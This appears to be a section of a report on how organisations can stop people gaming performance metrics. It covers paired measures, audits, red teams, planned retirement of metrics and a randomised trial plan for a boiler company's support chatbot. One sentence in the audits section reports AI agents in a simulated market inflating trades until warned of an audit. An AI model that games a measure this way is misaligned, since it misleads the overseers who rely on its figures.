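### Keeping a measure for diagnosis

A company can also measure something without rewarding it. *Don’t Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (Harris and Tayler, 2019) describes how Intermountain Healthcare, an American hospital group, measured its treatment of lower back pain. Most back pain goes away within a few weeks, while scans and surgery are expensive and can do harm. Intermountain tracked how often doctors waited at least four weeks before recommending either, but did not tie their pay to the figure. It set the target at 80% because some patients need treatment immediately, and a doctor could reach 100% only by making them wait too.

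Harris and Tayler quote a manager and a doctor who think the approach worked, but they give no figures on patients, and Tayler had advised Intermountain. An experiment in Akinyele's *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (2019) gives some support. Akinyele recruited 80 people online to play managers, and those whose pay depended on performance surrogated significantly more than those on fixed pay. Describing the company's culture as flexible or controlling made no difference, but participants only read about the culture for a few minutes, which is very different from working in it.

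Not tying pay to the measure probably reduces distortion without ending it, as the experiment by Black and colleagues and Amazon's token counts both suggest. The measure is safer if fewer people see it and managers use it only to decide what to investigate, as Shopify's head of engineering did with token spending.

### Paired measures

A target is less dangerous if the company also watches a second measure that gets worse when people improve the first in the wrong way. If a support team's target is the number of tickets closed, for example, the company can also count the customers who write again, since that number will rise when the team closes tickets too early. The two measures must have different errors. Star ratings and thumbs-up buttons are a poor pair because flattery raises both.

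Relying on one measure is not safe, even if it correlates strongly with the goal. Statisticians call a stand-in measure a surrogate, and *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the real outcome even though the two are strongly associated. Suppose the boiler company counts customers who do not ask for help again, and releases a new chatbot that makes it harder to ask again. The figures are for 1,000 customers each.

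| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who did not ask again | 600 | 750 |
| Of these, customers with a working boiler | 540 | 560 |
| Customers who asked again | 400 | 250 |
| Of these, customers with a working boiler | 100 | 40 |
| All customers with a working boiler | 640 | 600 |

With either chatbot, customers who did not ask again are several times as likely to have a working boiler as those who did. Yet the new chatbot raises the measure from 60% to 75% while 40 more customers go without heating. Checking the correlation would not reveal this, so the company has to check whether the boilers work, at least for a sample of customers.

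The case for paired measures as a defence against gaming rests mostly on reasoning. In *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found that people were less likely to mistake a measure for the strategy it represents (surrogation) when their pay depended on several measures. That result doesn't show whether a second measure exposes gaming.

### Audits and red teams

*Goodhart's Law* (Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues, 2022), a report from the American defence research organisation CNA, recommends collecting data secretly or after the work is over, and using data that the people being assessed did not produce. It also suggests a "red team" that tries to raise a proposed measure dishonestly before the organisation adopts it. An hour of this would probably have revealed the phone-menu trick at the boiler company.

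A small audit can find false records if they are widespread. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including a false record when 5% of all records are false, but a 45% chance when 1% are.

But such an audit misses a good deal of distortion. Strategic Finance distinguishes false reports from *operational distortion*, in which people change what they do to suit the measure and report it truthfully. Technicians who pick easy tickets and leave hard ones for weeks still have accurate records. An auditor can notice this only by asking the customers who are still waiting.

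Stumborg and colleagues base their advice on cases such as body counts in the Vietnam War, not on trials of audits. In the simulated coffee market, a one-sentence warning of an audit to AI agents stopped the inflated trades, but this result comes from a handful of runs. Secret checks may also make staff lose trust in their employer. Choosing in February which of January's records to examine has much the same effect, and the employer can tell staff about the practice as long as it keeps the choice secret.

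### Retiring a metric on a planned date

Organisations usually drop a metric only after it has done damage. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long relationships with its customers and tracked how many products each one held, aiming for eight. Employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Harris and Tayler report that the bank then stopped paying for cross-selling, abolished its sales goals, and began tracking at least a dozen measures of how it treats customers. Among other costs, the bank paid $185 million in initial fines and $142 million to settle a class-action lawsuit.

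An organisation can set a metric's retirement date when it introduces the metric. On that date, someone has to argue for keeping it, so the review doesn't have to wait for a scandal. The experiment by Wang and colleagues offers indirect support, since reconsidering a measure seemed to help their managers. It did not test an expiry date, however. Stumborg and colleagues go further and recommend changing measures at random, so that nobody knows which one to aim at.

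Either practice makes it harder to compare one year with the next. A company can keep some comparability by continuing to collect the old figure for a small sample without showing it to the team. Retiring a metric fails if the replacement has the same weakness, as when a company replaces a minimum number of tokens with a maximum.

### Randomised rollout

To find out whether the AI is worth having, which none of these remedies establishes, a company can give the tool to a randomly chosen group, withhold it from another, and compare their results on a measure fixed in advance. Weave's trial of its scheduling tool had a control group, so the company did not have to rely on anyone's impressions when it decided to scrap the tool.

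A company has to choose its measure of success before it sees the results, because with many numbers to pick from it can nearly always find one that improved. If a useless tool has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed on any one measure, and the company looks at ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one will look like a success is about 40%.

A manager whose job depends on the pilot may also design it to succeed. *Hyperopic Search* presents a formal model in which managers who fear replacement do this, so the organisation learns little from early experiments. In the model, the organisation can solve the problem if it sees both how the manager ran the experiment and the outcome, and commits beforehand to how it will judge them. The head of the desk at the boiler company might prefer a trial in June, when faults are few and simple. Random assignment prevents the head from choosing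 easy customers but not from choosing an easy month, so somebody else should set the dates.

The conditions of a test matter as much as its dates. INFORMS describes a Google model that, in tests, detected a diabetic eye disease as well as specialists did. In clinics in Thailand, older cameras, uneven lighting and unreliable internet made many images unusable, and nurses had to retake them. A trial in a few of those clinics that included patient throughput among its measures would very likely have revealed the problem before a wider launch.

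Randomised trials have weaknesses too. The groups may affect each other. If the chatbot takes calls away from the phone line, customers in the other group also wait less, and the comparison understates the benefit. A short trial can also miss harm that develops slowly. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which reports on a workshop of people who run experiments on digital services, calls longer experiments "immensely valuable" for checking whether a short-term measure predicts the long-term result, even if a company can run only a few.

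### A measurement plan for a support chatbot

The boiler company could combine several of these remedies. The plan below assumes that 10,000 customers a month ask for help and that about three quarters of those who phone have a working boiler a week later.

| Part of the plan | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get customers' boilers working again soon, at a cost it can afford |
| Trial | For three winter months, send a random half of customers to the chatbot first and the other half straight to the phone line |
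| Main measure | Phone 1,500 randomly chosen customers in each half every month, and record the share whose boiler works seven days after they first asked for help |
| First check | Calculate the cost per customer who asked for help, including engineers' visits |
| Second check | Use the engineers' records to count customers who need a visit within 30 days of saying that their boiler works |
| Audit | Have somebody outside the support desk call 100 of the sampled customers again each month, without notice to the desk, and read their chats |
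| Stopping rule | Stop at once if the chatbot fails to tell a customer who smells gas to leave the house, or if its half is more than 5 percentage points behind in any month |

The main measure counts customers who gave up as failures. The old count recorded 3,400 of them as successes in December. The desk could still improve the main measure by sending an engineer to every customer, but that would raise the cost. It could also talk customers through a reset that works for only a fortnight, but the engineers' records would then show more visits. None of the measures affects anybody's bonus.

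After three months, the company keeps the chatbot only if it costs at least 10% less per customer and the company can rule out a loss of more than 3 percentage points on the main measure. With 4,500 customers in each sample, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the chatbot passes on the main measure if its half is no more than 1.2 points behind. A chatbot as good as the phone line has about a 91% chance of passing this test, while one that leaves 3 more customers in every 100 without heating has about a 2.5% chance. The monthly limit of 5 points is looser because the monthly samples are smaller, and a chatbot as good as the phone line would exceed it by chance less than once in a thousand months.

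The 100 repeat calls have a 95% chance of including at least one false record if 3% of the records are false, but only a 39% chance if 0.5% are. The plan's main weakness is that some customers will not answer the phone. If many more answer in one half than in the other, the company should treat the result as inconclusive.

At three minutes each, the calls take about 150 hours a month, which is nearly a full-time job. After the trial, the company can limit the calls to 400 customers a month, 200 who still go straight to the phone line and 200 who use the chatbot. Over a year, that is enough to detect a change of roughly 2.5 points. The company should also set a date, perhaps a year ahead, when somebody has to justify keeping the seven-day measure.

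### Objections to more measures and to more judgement

One objection to these methods is that they take attention. A manager who sees five measures rise and seven fall still has to decide whether things are going well, and may choose whichever answer is convenient. Combining the measures into one index requires the same judgement when choosing the weights. The workshop participants valued simple indices because decision-makers trust them, but recognised that an inaccurate index loses that trust. This is a good reason to have one main measure and two checks instead of twelve measures of equal importance.

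People can also game several measures at once. Suppose that after the trial the boiler company stops offering support to owners of boilers more than 15 years old. All three measures improve, because a larger share of the remaining customers have a working boiler after a week, each costs less to support, and fewer need a second visit. But the people with the least reliable boilers get no help. Adding more measures of the remaining customers would not reveal this. The company has to decide in advance which customers to count, and report separately how many people it turned away.

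Others would rather measure less and trust managers' judgement, though even critics of measurement rarely go that far. *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a defence of metrics in MIT Sloan Management Review, presents the historian Jerry Muller as a leading critic, but his complaint is about "not metrics, but metric fixation". Managers using their judgement can consider what the numbers omit, such as the support worker's write-ups of unusual faults, but they can also promote a friend or whoever writes the most appealing weekly explanation. An employee with good figures can challenge an unfair decision more easily than one who can only dispute the manager's opinion.

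Bentley's experiment cannot resolve this, because it involved a temporary boss and a small bonus rather than years of office friendships and a promotion. Removing names from the explanations would help in a department of 200, but in a team of six everybody would recognise the writing. A small team could instead keep the outcome figures beside the explanations and require a manager who departs from the figures to give a reason that someone outside the team can check.
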